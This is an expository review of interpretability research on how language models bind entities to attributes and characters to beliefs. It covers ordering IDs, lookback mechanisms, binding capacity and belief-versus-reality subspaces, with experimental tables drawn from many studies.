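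Feng and Steinhardt found an exception to binding by ID in multiple-choice questions. They listed the options before the question, so the model had to store which letter went with which answer. One text had "C: Negative" and then "A: Positive", and another swapped the letters. They copied the activations at the end of each option from one text into the other. Both texts had the same words and the same IDs at those positions, since "Negative" came first each time. If the model had used IDs, the copying would have changed nothing, but it almost completely reversed which letter the model gave. The vector at each option must have contained its letter, a mechanism they call *direct binding*.

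Direct binding is closer to a list than to a system of reusable parts, because the model stores "Negative with C" as one record. If models bound believers to beliefs this way, correct answers about Anna wouldn't be evidence of separate parts for Anna and for what she believes. Researchers found this exception in one model with 13 billion parameters, further trained to follow instructions. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) mentions a later proposal that models answer multiple-choice questions by finding the answer's place in the list of options, so direct binding may not be typical even for multiple-choice questions.

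### Ordering IDs

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found that the IDs mostly record order. Their texts list the contents of seven boxes. In one text, Box Z contains coffee, Box M a stone and Box H a map, and the question is what Box Z contains. They collected the vectors at the box's letter in the question and used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. In the middle layers of Llama 2, the boxes' positions along one direction followed the order in which the text mentioned them, regardless of their letters. They called this position the box's *ordering ID*.

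Dai and colleagues changed which item the model assigned to a box by moving the box's vector along the line that encodes order. When they moved the vector for Box Z one step, the model answered "stone" instead of "coffee", and after two steps it answered "map". The steps don't match the list exactly, since the model answered "map" again after three steps, then skipped "coat" and answered "string" after four. Their explanation is that each place in the order covers a stretch of the line, so a step can fall short of the next stretch or jump over it.

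The ordering ID isn't simply a count of words, since it hardly changed when an opening phrase like "I will find out that" moved every box further into the text without changing their order. Feng and Steinhardt could still find that position doesn't matter because they moved the vectors after the model had written the IDs into them, so the IDs moved with them.

Recombination needs an index of this kind, which does not depend on what it indexes. Most of Dai and colleagues' texts combine 523 names with 224 objects, for 117,152 possible pairs. A model with ordering IDs needs only one vector for each name and each object, plus two half-IDs for each of seven places, or 761 vectors in all. It can add the ID for "second" to a new name as it would to any other, without relearning the ID.

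An ordering ID does not by itself bind an entity to an attribute. When Dai and colleagues rewrote their texts so that the objects and boxes were unrelated, as in "the bell and Box F are scattered around", the model still numbered them. It seems to number things whether or not the text relates them, and to use matching numbers to pair them when a question requires it. How it does this is less clear, because the study examined only the vectors in the question, not those in the text the question is about.

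Later work extends the idea to entities with several attributes each. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) reports that the vector at an attribute contains two numbers, one for the entity and one for the kind of relation, in a small shared subspace. This resembles Evans's grid, which has a row for each individual, such as John, and a column for each property, such as happiness. The model's rows and columns instead stand for "first mentioned", "second mentioned" and so on, and the model numbers them anew for every text. According to *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), models also use ordering IDs for characters, objects and states in stories about belief.

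### Three ways to retrieve an answer

Most of this evidence comes from short lists. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, used lists of up to 20 groups, and found that order alone can't explain how models answer questions about them. Take the text "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea", followed by a question about what Tim loves. They distinguish three ways in which a model could find the answer:

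- *Positional retrieval* uses the fact that Tim is in the fourth group, and fetches the drink or food from the fourth group.
- *Lexical retrieval* uses the word "Tim", and fetches whatever goes with that word.
- *Reflexive retrieval* uses a pointer to the answer itself, "tea", which an earlier step has already found.

Some questions require reflexive retrieval. The vector at "tea" can contain the information that tea goes with Tim, so a search for Tim can end there. But to answer "Who loves tea?", the model has to find "Tim", whose vector can't contain anything about the later word "tea". The model therefore sends a pointer to Tim forward to "tea". When the question mentions tea, the model retrieves the pointer and follows it back to "Tim".

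In ordinary reading, all three lead to the same answer. To separate them, Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote a second text that pairs the same words differently, "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea," and asked what Ann loves. In an interchange intervention, they copied the vector at the last token from the run on this text into the run on the original text and its question about Tim. They copied it at the last layer before the model retrieves the answer, so the vector should contain whatever the model uses to look the answer up.

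| What the copied vector contains | What the model should now answer |
|---|---|
| "Second group" | Jam, from the second group of the original |
| "Ann" | Ale, which Ann loves in the original |
| A pointer to "pie" | Pie |
| Nothing relevant | Tea |

The third row is ambiguous because pie is also the correct answer in the second text, so the copied vector might contain the answer rather than a pointer to it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested this by replacing the pie in the second text with cod, which isn't in the original. When they copied the vector at the same layer, the model didn't output "cod". We would expect this if the vector held a pointer to a word missing from the original text. When they copied the vector one layer later, after the model had fetched the answer, the model did output "cod".

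They ran two of their tasks on nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and all ten tasks on two of the smaller models. The results were similar throughout. Positional retrieval dominated for groups at the beginning and end of the list. In the middle of a 20-group list, it accounted for only about 20% of answers in the smallest Gemma model. Many of the remaining answers came from groups near the right position, as if the model had located the position only approximately. The model relied more on the other two kinds of retrieval there, mostly using the pointer when the answer was the first item in its group and the word when the answer was the last.

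The decline depends mainly on how many groups the model has to keep apart, rather than on the length of the text. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues padded short lists with filler sentences until they were as long as the 20-group lists, the results stayed close to those for unpadded short lists.

They then wrote down how the three signals combine. Let p, l and r be the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive signals indicate. The score for group i is

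score(i) = w_pos × N(i; p, σ²) + w_lex (only if i = l) + w_ref (only if i = r)

N is a bell curve centred on p, with a width σ that varies with p. The positional signal therefore gives some support to neighbouring groups, while the other two signals support one group each. The weights w_lex and w_ref depend on the group's position in the list. Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted these numbers to part of their data and used the formula to predict the model's probabilities in the rest.

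The predicted probabilities had an average similarity of 0.95 to the actual ones, where 1 means identical. The 95% agreement in the paper's summary refers to this similarity, not to the share of answers predicted correctly. A formula that puts all the probability on the group at position p scored 0.44, worse than treating all 20 groups as equally likely. Keeping all three signals but replacing the bell curve with a single spike gave 0.85, so the blur is a real part of how the model retrieves answers.

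### Does it matter which word it is?

Lexical retrieval depends on the particular word, unlike retrieval by ordering ID. The model carries "Ann" forward and matches it to the place that "Ann" marks. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues replaced Ann in the second text with Max, who wasn't in the original, the copied vector carried a word that matched nothing in the original text. The model then relied on position instead and often picked a neighbouring group. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) also finds separate subspaces for the order and word signals in attention queries and keys. The word subspace has more dimensions, presumably because there are many more words to distinguish than places in a list.

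This weakens the claim that models bind with content-neutral indices alone, but it less clearly weakens the case for recombination. A computer program looks up a variable's value by its name, and although the name is as specific as "Ann", the lookup procedure is the same for every name. Lexical retrieval could be general in this way too. It is also closer than ordering IDs to what Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind, since their theory requires a symbol for Ann that means the same thing wherever it occurs.

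If the lookup worked for some words and not for others, a model's failures could depend on who the text was about, which Evans's constraint rules out. For example, a model might match "Ann" reliably because the name is common, and do worse with a name it had rarely encountered. Gur-Arieh and colleagues drew on between 23 and 80 items for each part of a task, such as John, Mary, the toy and the medicine, so we can't infer much about unusual names from their results. Positional retrieval is less precise in the middle of a list, but this is less worrying because it affects whoever is in that position. It looks more like a limit on memory than an inability to think about a particular person.

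Matching words also has limits. A search for "Carol" can't distinguish between a Carol from Italy and one from Japan, and a search for "Samantha" misses information about "Charly", even if both names refer to the same woman.

### How binding develops in training

Smolensky built multiplication into his networks by hand, whereas a transformer must learn binding in training. *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (Wu, Geiger and Millière, 2025) investigates how this happens in a small transformer with 37.8 million parameters, trained from scratch on 450,000 short programs. Each program has 16 lines that set a letter equal to a digit or another letter, and a last line naming the letter whose value the model must find. For example, if the program contains b = 8, q = b and z = q, then z is 8. The model had to follow chains of up to four such steps and ignore lines that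 didn't affect the answer.

It learned in three phases:

| Phase | Accuracy | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 12% | Answered with some digit |
| 2 | About 56% | Mostly gave the digit from the first or second line |
| 3 | Over 99.9% by the end | Followed the chain |

The trick in the second phase worked so often because the programs tended to start their longer chains near the top.

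Wu and colleagues then used interchange interventions to trace how the digit travelled through the trained model. It generally moved along the chain from one line to the next. One attention head took part in both the second and third steps, so the model reused at least some of its parts. They also found separate subspaces for the letters and the digits. Swapping only the digit subspace changed the answer as predicted 92% of the time, and swapping only the letter subspace did so 87% of the time. This is good evidence that the model represents a variable separately from its value.

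But the model kept using its early trick. When the answer was on the first line, it often moved the digit straight to the end in the first layers, without following the chain, and it used the general method only when the trick would have failed. Although its scores were nearly perfect, the model used different internal routes for different cases, which its answers alone would not have revealed. By Vegner and colleagues' distinction, its behaviour was systematic, but only some of it came from the systematic mechanism.

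The test programs were also a random sample of the same kind of program used in training. Twenty-six letters and ten digits allow only 260 direct pairings, and the training set almost certainly contained all of them. The study therefore shows that a transformer can learn a general procedure for binding when its training rewards one, but it doesn't test whether the procedure extends to pairings absent from training.

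### How many pairs can a model keep apart?

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, gave models a list of names paired with tasks and asked which task went with one of the names. They measured a model's capacity as the number of pairs at which its recall had fallen about halfway from its single-pair level to chance. Among 29 models with up to 12 billion parameters, capacity ranged from 3 pairs to 24, the most the test could measure. The median was 3 for models trained with methods from before 2023 and 16 for models trained with newer methods.

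Larger models tend to have more capacity, but not always. When Ravulapalli and Chadha took finer measurements of models with up to 3 billion parameters, including some they had already measured, capacity grew roughly as the number of parameters to the power of 0.82, so doubling a model's size multiplied its capacity by about 1.8. In the original measurements, however, the capacity of the older Pythia models stayed between 3 and 6 across sizes from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. All of these models are small by the standards of 2026, so we can infer little from these results about the limits of the best current ones.

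Ravulapalli and Chadha also found that a pair's place in the list predicted which questions the models got wrong. Adding the similarity between the models' vectors for the names barely improved the prediction. This fits Gur-Arieh and colleagues' finding that the order signal gets blurred, though not perfectly, because recall was best for early pairs and didn't recover at the end of the list. Ravulapalli and Chadha suggest that the 256 tokens of filler before the question may be responsible.

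A wrong answer doesn't show whether the model lost the pair or had it and failed to retrieve it. Suppose that a model keeps a pair with probability s, retrieves a pair it has kept with probability a, and otherwise guesses correctly with probability b. Then

recall = b + (1 − b) × s × a

If b is 0.04, a model that loses half the pairs and retrieves the rest perfectly has a recall of 0.52. A model that retrieves only half the pairs but still holds the information about all of them has the same recall.

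Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) looked inside models to separate the two in *Legible Failures*. They gave 16 models lists of eight name-task pairs and trained a probe to predict the correct task from the vector at the end of the question. On questions that a model got wrong, the probe's prediction was right about 32% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% by chance. The prediction changed when they asked about a different name, so it didn't depend only on which tasks were in the list. If the probe was otherwise guessing, the correct pair was readable in roughly a fifth of the failures.

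They also tested whether this information could be used, by pushing the vector in eight models towards the task the probe had read, without checking whether the probe was right. Accuracy rose in all eight, by 17 percentage points on average. Some of the failures therefore resemble those of the distracted child who knows where the toy is but doesn't look there. In the other failures, the information may have been lost, or the probe may have missed it.

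### Two pairs on one word

Binding by addition works because each pair has its own tokens, so it should become ambiguous when two pairs have to share one. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) tested sentences like "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." Nothing before the word "food" reveals what either person's verb applies to, so the model has to attach both Alice's preparing and Bob's consuming to that word or to the punctuation after it. If it only added up representations of Alice, Bob, preparing and consuming, the sum would be the same if Bob prepared the food and Alice consumed it.

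Many models did surprisingly poorly on this. Qwen3-32B was barely better than chance, and much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, often got it wrong. When Bogdan and Lindsey wrote each fact as a separate sentence, most models were nearly perfect. They also did much better with "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob", where each fact can be stored at a different name. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, two of the newest models in the study, mostly succeeded even with the difficult sentences, though it isn't known how.

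The models that failed had room to represent a second entity. Bogdan and Lindsey gave Qwen3-32B descriptions of eight characters, and a probe could read both the current character's trait and the previous character's trait from a single token. These traits were in largely separate subspaces, which Bogdan and Lindsey call *slots*. The model used the previous character's slot to identify who came after Alice and to detect that two neighbours had opposite traits. But when the question was who is tall, changing that slot had no effect, because the model drew its answer from the tokens that first described the tall character.

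Evans asked whether a thinker has the resources for a thought. These models apparently have the resources to represent that Alice prepares food, since they do so when the sentence stands alone, but they can't extract the thought from one particular way of writing it. Bogdan and Lindsey had the models answer immediately, and they point out that a model that reasons in writing first will often split the difficult sentence into two easy ones.

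## How language models bind characters to what they believe

Stories often don't state what a character believes, so readers must infer it from what the character did and saw. Prakash and colleagues (ICLR 2026) traced how three language models infer beliefs in very simple stories. They found that the models number the characters in order of appearance and use each character's number to look up what that character believes.

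### Bob's bottle and Carla's cup

Their dataset, *CausalToM*, consists of stories that each have two characters, two objects and two states. In one story, set in a busy restaurant, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model has to answer what one character believes one of the containers holds. Under the instructions given before the story, a character has a belief about a container only if they filled it or could see someone fill it, and the answer is otherwise "unknown". The right answer is therefore "coffee" for Carla and the cup, and "unknown" for Carla and the bottle. Some stories also mention who can see whom.

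Prakash and colleagues wrote new stories because an interchange intervention requires pairs of stories that differ in one respect and both make sense. Earlier benchmarks rarely allow such pairs. In one BigToM story, for example, opening a gate releases flood water, and the rest of the story makes no sense if the gate stays shut.

Simple as the stories are, many models do badly on them. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was right 72% of the time on stories that don't mention who can see whom, and 31% of the time on those that do. Three models scored above 80% on both kinds:

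| Model | Without visibility | With visibility |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 96% | 91% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 95% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct | 88% | 97% |

All three date from 2024. Each experiment used 80 samples that the model had answered correctly, so the findings concern only how these models reach correct answers. The most detailed results are for Llama-3-70B.

### How a lookback works

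When the model processes the word "coffee", it has no information about whether the question that follows will be about Bob, Carla or neither of them. Labelling the coffee so that it can be retrieved at a later token takes much less computation than working out an answer to every possible question in advance.

Prakash and colleagues call the mechanism that does this a *lookback*. The model copies one piece of information to two tokens. The copy at the earlier token, the *address*, sits beside information that may be needed later, the *payload*. The copy at the later token is the *pointer*. An attention head at the later token forms its query from the pointer and its key from the address. Because the pointer and address are copies of the same information, the query and key match, and the head brings the payload to the later token.

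In CausalToM, the copied information is the ordering IDs of the people, containers and drinks. The model uses these IDs in two lookbacks. The *binding lookback* goes from the person and the container to the ordering ID of the right drink, and the *answer lookback* goes from that ID to the drink.

### From Carla to coffee

Suppose the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. In Llama-3-70B, which has 80 layers, the information is in the following places:

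| Layers | Token | What its vector contains |
|---|---|---|
| 20–34 | "Carla" and "cup" in the story | "Second person" and "second container" |
| 33–38 | "coffee" in the story | Copies of both, as an address, and "second drink", as the payload |
| By 34 | The last token of the prompt | "Second person" and "second container", as a pointer |
| 34–52 | The last token | "Second drink" |
| After 56 | The last token | "Coffee" |

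The pointer reaches the last token through the words "Carla" and "cup" in the question. It matches the address at "coffee" and not the address at "beer" ("first person, first container"), so the binding lookback fetches the ID "second drink". Between layers 52 and 56, the answer lookback uses this ID as a new pointer and fetches the word "coffee".

If the question is what Carla believes the bottle contains, the pointer is "second person, first container", which matches neither drink. That fits the correct answer, "unknown". But the program Prakash and colleagues wrote to express their hypothesis has no step that turns a failed match into "unknown", so it gives a better account of how the model finds a belief than of how it reports the lack of one.

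### The patched pointer

The best evidence for the answer lookback comes from two stories built so that copying a pointer produces an answer that is correct in neither. The base is the story above, where the model answers the question about Carla and the cup with "coffee". The source story puts Carla and her cup first and uses two new drinks. Carla's drink is now tea, so the model answers the same question with "tea".

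Prakash and colleagues copied the vector at the last token from the source run into the base run, one layer at a time. When they copied it after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases, as expected once the vector contains the answer. But when they copied it at any layer from 34 to 52, the model consistently answered "beer".

Beer is the wrong answer in the base story, and the source story doesn't mention it. If the copied vector had contained "Carla" or "Carla's cup", the model would have found Carla in the base story and still answered "coffee". We would expect "beer" if the vector contained "first drink", since the first drink is tea in the source story and beer in the base story. Copying only a small subspace of the vector gave the same result.

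### Swapping the labels

Researchers tested the binding lookback with two stories that had the same words but put Bob's and Carla's sentences in the opposite order. They replaced the vectors at "beer" and "coffee" in the original story with the vectors at the same words in the reordered one. Because the words matched, the swap changed only their addresses. "Beer" now had the address "second person, second container", and the model answered that Carla believes the cup contains beer. The effect was strongest at layers 33 to 38.

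Swapping only the ordering IDs at the people and containers left the answer unchanged, as expected, because the model copies the new IDs into both the address and the pointer, which still match. When the researchers also froze the vectors at the two drinks, so that the addresses kept the old IDs, the swap reversed the answer at layers 20 to 34. Feng and Steinhardt's binding IDs for people and countries behaved the same way.

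In a further test of the agent position, the researchers asked about a character and the other character's container, which should get the answer "unknown". When they changed only the ordering ID of the character in the question, the model named the drink in that container. Changing only the container's ID also made it name a drink. So in the question, the model represents who holds the belief separately from which object the belief is about. The researchers didn't test for this separation at the drinks, where they always moved the person's ID, the container's ID and the drink's ID together.

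### When one character can see another

Suppose the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions but Carla can't observe his. Bob now has a belief about the cup, although he never touched it. Prakash and colleagues propose that the model handles this with a third lookback, the *visibility lookback*. The model gives the sentence about who can see whom its own ID. It keeps one copy of the ID at that sentence as an address and places another at the question as a pointer. It then uses the two copies to bring information about the character Bob can see to the question.

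The experiment used pairs of stories that differed in whether the character in the question could see the other character. The aim was to change the model's answer from "unknown" to the name of the drink by copying vectors from one run to the other.

| Vectors copied | Layers at which the answer changed |
|---|---|
| The visibility sentence | 10–23 |
| The question and what follows it | After 31 |
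| Both | After 10 |

The gap between layers 23 and 31 supports the proposal. If the sentence holds an address and the question holds a pointer, changing only one of them creates a mismatch, and the copying has no effect until the researcher changes both. Copying one or the other should always work if the information instead moved from the sentence to the question at some layer.

It is less clear what the visibility lookback retrieves. Prakash and colleagues suspect that it retrieves the observed character's ordering ID, which the model could then use to find that character's drink. When they stopped the second visibility sentence from drawing on earlier sentences, the intervention worked less well. This suggests that the model carries important information from those sentences into the second visibility sentence, but doesn't identify that information. With only two characters, the model's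 answers also can't distinguish the rule "Bob also knows what Carla knows" from "Bob knows everything". The first rule would pass one agent's beliefs to another, as recombination requires, while the second would only switch between two settings.

A third character would separate the two, since Bob could see Carla but not Dev. Prakash and colleagues tried stories with three characters, three objects and three states. All three models succeeded when the stories left out who could see whom, and interventions on Qwen2.5-14B showed that it used the same binding and answer lookbacks. But none reliably solved the version with visibility, so there were too few dependable correct answers to analyze.

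Steele and colleagues found a simpler case that models can solve. Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only one of them do it. If Carol had learned about both actions, the text would not determine which colour she believes the cup is. When the researchers changed which painter Carol saw, the model's answer about her belief changed to that painter's colour in 98.5% to 99.5% of cases, depending on the model. Models with seven billion parameters can therefore use visibility to select one person's action out of two. The researchers changed the text rather than the model's internal activity, so the result doesn't show that the visibility lookback makes this selection. Carol is also the only observer, so the model never has to work out whose view the question is about.

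### The same method in other models and stories

The lookbacks don't seem to be limited to one model. Prakash and colleagues repeated their main experiments on Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B and got similar results, though they copied only whole vectors because searching for subspaces would have taken too much computing power.

Prakash and colleagues also tested Llama-3-70B on BigToM, whose stories are more varied and include false beliefs. In one story, somebody has replaced oat milk with almond milk, and the right answer is "almond milk". They copied in the last token's vector from an unrelated story whose answer, "thrilling plot", was the first of its two states. When they did this at layers 33 to 51, the model switched to "oat milk", the first state in its own story. From layer 59, it answered "thrilling plot". A vector that encodes "the first one" can therefore work in a story about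 something else. The visibility experiments gave the same pattern as before, at slightly different layers. They call the BigToM evidence preliminary because its stories didn't allow them to repeat every test.

Prakash and colleagues also found that the subspaces carrying this information in BigToM differ considerably from those in CausalToM. The model apparently follows the same steps in both, but with different parts of its activity. A model with one representation of "first" for CausalToM and another for BigToM would be like Aguilera Dreyse's imaginary bee with its two yellows. The finding doesn't establish that the model has two, because searches on different data can pick out different directions even if the model has a part that serves both. Testing the subspace from one set of stories on the other would help settle this, but they left that for later work.

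### Can anyone be the believer?

Within CausalToM, the case for generality over agents is good. Prakash and colleagues point out that Carla's ordering ID, "second", doesn't depend on her name. So if Dev took her place, he would get the same ID, and the same lookbacks would find his drink. The requirement on change of agent calls for this kind of mechanism, and a list of familiar cases wouldn't behave this way when a researcher swaps the IDs.

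But "second person" refers to Carla only because, before the lookbacks, the model gives the name in the question the ID of the same name in the story. In the researchers' written-out program, this step is a single dictionary lookup. Their experiments show that the ID arrives, but provide much less evidence about how the model matches the names. If it uses lexical retrieval, it may be less reliable for rare names, however general the later steps are. CausalToM also uses the same name in the story and the question, so it doesn't test whether the model can attribute beliefs to a character identified by a description. An attributor who can identify Carla as the woman with the cup should be able to say what that woman believes.

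In the templates, the first person always fills the first container with the first drink, so the person, container and drink in a sentence always share a number. Part of what looks like an ID for the drink could therefore be an ID for the sentence. Rewriting the stories so that the second person fills the first container would help distinguish the two.

### Two people and one cup

Perhaps the most serious limitation is that no character in CausalToM has a false belief. Bob and Carla each fill their own container, and neither touches the other's. A character's belief about a container is so either correct or missing, and a model can answer every question by tracking who filled or saw what. Butterfill and Apperly's registrations would be enough for that, as would the ability to distinguish people who know from people who don't. BigToM includes false beliefs, but the experiments on it test one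 character's belief at a time. Neither dataset tests cases where Anna believes a cup is blue and Ben believes the same cup is green.

Conflicting beliefs about the same object would be a harder test of the binding lookback. In CausalToM, the container alone identifies the drink, and the person matters only for deciding whether to answer "unknown". If Anna and Ben have different beliefs about one cup, both addresses contain the same object, so the model has to use the believer to choose between them.

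Some studies come close to this case. Steele and colleagues told GPT-4o mini what a character believed about an object's colour and then had somebody repaint it. If the character could see the repainting, the model reported the new colour 91% of the time, and if not, it kept the old colour 84% of the time. The model thus updated the character's belief according to what the character saw, but there was no second believer to keep track of. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments that an AI system designed and ran on Pythia-1B, a much smaller model. They concern people with a false belief, such as someone who thinks the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles when it is in New Jersey. Disabling one attention head cut the model's accuracy about the person's belief from 86% to 34%, while its accuracy about the fact stayed at 71%. This separates belief from fact but,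 like the first study, does not separate one believer from another.

Some models also seem to treat the characters in a story unequally. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) tests OLMo-2 13B on stories in which one character moves an object that another character is going to look for. The model was best at tracking the beliefs of the character who was looking. It often failed to infer where the character who had moved the object would search, though it was better at identifying who had moved it. If the model gave both characters an ID and used the same lookback for each, we would expect no such gap. Perhaps it had learned a solution that works for the character who is looking but not for the one who moved the object. A version of this model also did poorly on CausalToM, so the result doesn't count against the lookbacks in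 the three stronger models.

False beliefs usually arise because something changes while a person is away, so how models handle change matters. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, studied this with texts about boxes whose contents people add, move or remove. They trained probes on the last token's vector in CodeLlama-13B. The probes correctly classified whether an object was in the box the question was about nearly 90% of the time, but located the objects among all the boxes less than 30% of the time. The model seems to gather the relevant information when it reaches the question, rather than keeping an up-to-date record of every box.

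Adding an object to a box works much like the lookbacks in CausalToM and uses the same subspaces as the original list of contents. When an object is removed, the model keeps the link between the object and its box but marks the object with a tag that suppresses it as an answer everywhere. Tang and colleagues used this to predict mistakes that the model then made.

A tag like this would be a problem for belief attribution. If Ben takes the key from the drawer while Anna is out, "key" is no longer a correct answer about what is in the drawer, but it is still correct about what Anna believes is there. Tang and colleagues didn't test beliefs, and models may handle them some other way. But a model with only this way of removing things would tend to remove them from everyone's beliefs at once.

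### Beliefs about beliefs

None of the lookback experiments test beliefs about other beliefs. Behavioural tests of these exist, but many are easier than they look. Steele and colleagues used a prompt saying that Ben thinks the cup is blue and Anna knows it is red, then asked what Anna thinks Ben thinks. Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly 9% of the time before it was trained to follow instructions and 94% of the time afterwards. Prompting the earlier version to work out Ben's belief first, and then Anna's view of it, raised its score to about 99%. But Ben does think the cup is blue, so a model can answer correctly from Ben's belief alone.

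*Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found similar shortcuts throughout the standard tests. For example, a test might ask where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is. If all four watched the cake's last move together and know that they did, that one event settles the answer. The paper therefore counts how many different events a reader needs to settle what Amy thinks, what Amy thinks Ben thinks, and so on down the chain. A question with four believers should need four events, but only 2.5% of such questions did in Hi-ToM, a benchmark for nested beliefs.

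They wrote new questions that need a separate event for every believer and gave them to four recent models, which had to answer without reasoning in writing first:

| Believers in the question | Average of four models | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.5% | 92.0% |
| 2 | 44.6% | 62.0% |
| 3 | 43.6% | 58.5% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 32.5% |
| 5 | 21.9% | 36.0% |

In a small pilot, people who couldn't reread the stories did no better, getting about 9% of the questions with four or five believers right. Failing at this depth is therefore weak evidence that an attributor lacks the concept of belief. The drop from one believer to two is stronger evidence, because the five requirements include embedding with two agents.

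When models got a nested question wrong, they often used the event that settles a shorter chain of believers. Asked what Amy thinks Ben thinks, for example, they used the event that settles what Amy thinks. You et al. then had each model write out, once per story, who saw each event and who knew that they had seen it, and an ordinary program searched these records for the answer. On questions with five believers, GPT-6 Sol's score rose from 44% with its own step-by-step reasoning to 90% with this method. The model could evidently extract most of the information about who saw what, but had more trouble finding the right piece of it for a long chain of believers.

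## Whether the parts of a belief attribution are represented separately

A model can recombine agents and contents only if it can change one without changing the other. If its representation of "Anna believes the cup is blue" has no separate parts, that representation won't help it represent Ben as believing the same thing. In two papers from July 2026, Steele and colleagues looked for such parts and found good evidence that models represent a colour separately from whether it is believed or actual, but much less evidence about how models represent the believer.

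### Decoding a whole belief

Earlier studies tested only whether a model's activity contains information about a character's belief. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used BigToM stories, such as one in which somebody swaps Noor's oat milk for almond milk. They followed each story with a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk" and trained linear probes on the output of each attention head in Mistral-7B at the last token. One probe predicted whether the statement was true from Noor's point of view, and another whether it was true from an all-knowing observer's. Many heads carried information about the observer's view. Probes on most heads could not predict Noor's view, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers did so with over 80% accuracy.

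To test whether the model uses this information, they shifted the activity of the best attention heads in the direction representing "true for the character, false for the observer". Each story had a version in which the character saw the change and one in which she didn't.

| | True belief | False belief | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, before | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Mistral-7B, after | 85% | 66% | 58% |
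| DeepSeek-7B, before | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-7B, after | 63% | 74% | 38% |

The push clearly improved Mistral-7B's performance, while random pushes had little effect. DeepSeek-7B did better on false beliefs but worse on true ones, and it got both versions right about as often as before, so the push may mostly have changed which answer it tended to give.

Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues extended the probing to 12 models in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (2024). Their probes did no better than chance when trained on shuffled labels, so the earlier success probably didn't come from the probes' flexibility. Information about the observer's view generally appeared in the first layers, and information about the character's view in the middle ones. But accuracy could fall when they changed the prompt in ways that left the right answer the same, such as adding ten random tokens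 or a statement from an unrelated story. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that information about the observer's view was fairly robust to such changes, while information about the character's view was fragile.

These probes give a yes-or-no result for a complete statement, so they don't show whether its parts are represented separately. A model could pass even if it stored Noor's belief about oat milk as a single indivisible record. Each story also has only one protagonist, so the probes never have to distinguish her belief from anyone else's.

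### One slot for stated and inferred beliefs

A text can state a belief, as in "Anna believes the cup is blue", or leave the reader to infer it from what somebody saw. Steele and colleagues found that changing which painter Carol saw almost always changed the model's answer about her belief. But when the text stated the belief and they added a sentence about what the character saw, the answer stayed the same in every case in two Qwen models and in 95% of cases in Mistral-7B. The models therefore seem to determine stated and inferred beliefs in different ways.

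For each kind of belief, they then used distributed alignment search to find an eight-dimensional subspace that controls the answer. They tested each subspace on the other kind of belief. A score of 1 means the subspace has as much control there as it has over its own kind, and 0 means it has no more than a random subspace. The scores ranged from 0.74 to 0.97 in base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions.

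So these models represent the believed colour in much the same way whether the belief is stated or inferred. Steele and colleagues call the shared subspace a *value slot*. The sharing is partial, because the subspaces for stated and inferred beliefs overlap in only about three of their eight dimensions. In an instruction-tuned Qwen model, the subspace for stated beliefs scored 0.47 on inferred ones, while the subspace for inferred beliefs scored 0.89 on stated ones.

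### The same slot for belief and reality

The next texts contained a belief and a conflicting fact, as in "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." If the slot held "Anna believes the cup is blue" as a single unit, a subspace trained on questions about Anna should have little effect on the answer about the real cup.

The subspace trained on belief controlled answers about reality, and vice versa, at 95% of full strength in Qwen2.5-14B, 89% in Mistral-7B and 87% in OLMo-2-7B, compared with about 3% for a random subspace. The result held at five layers of a smaller Qwen model, and also when Steele and colleagues replaced the colours with materials.

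The model uses the same representation of blue for Anna's beliefs and for real cups, which is close to what Evans wanted from a concept. Aguilera Dreyse's imaginary bee, by contrast, has one representation of yellow for flowers and another for hives. The model's shared representation also fits Heal's claim that the ability to think about people's thoughts extends the ability to think about what those thoughts are about.

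The subspace might instead hold the colour to name next, since the copying in the paper's worked example happens at the moment of answering. Such a subspace would control every answer that is a colour, whatever the question. It would still be a reusable part, but it would be used to produce answers rather than to attribute beliefs. This is probably not the full explanation, because the transfer also held a quarter of the way through the layers, which is early for a model to have determined its next word.

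### A router at the question

Something other than the slot has to determine whether the model answers with the belief or the fact. Steele and colleagues found it at the last token of the question and named it the *router*.

Suppose the text is "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red. The cup is". The question doesn't mention belief, and models usually answer "red". The researchers take a separate text about a belief, with a different object and a different colour, such as a bowl that somebody believes is green. They copy a small part of the vector from the end of that text into the end of the question about the cup. The colours differ so that the answer reveals what the copied part contains:

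| What the copied part contains | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| The colour from the other text | Green |
| "Answer with the belief" | Blue |
| Nothing relevant | Red |

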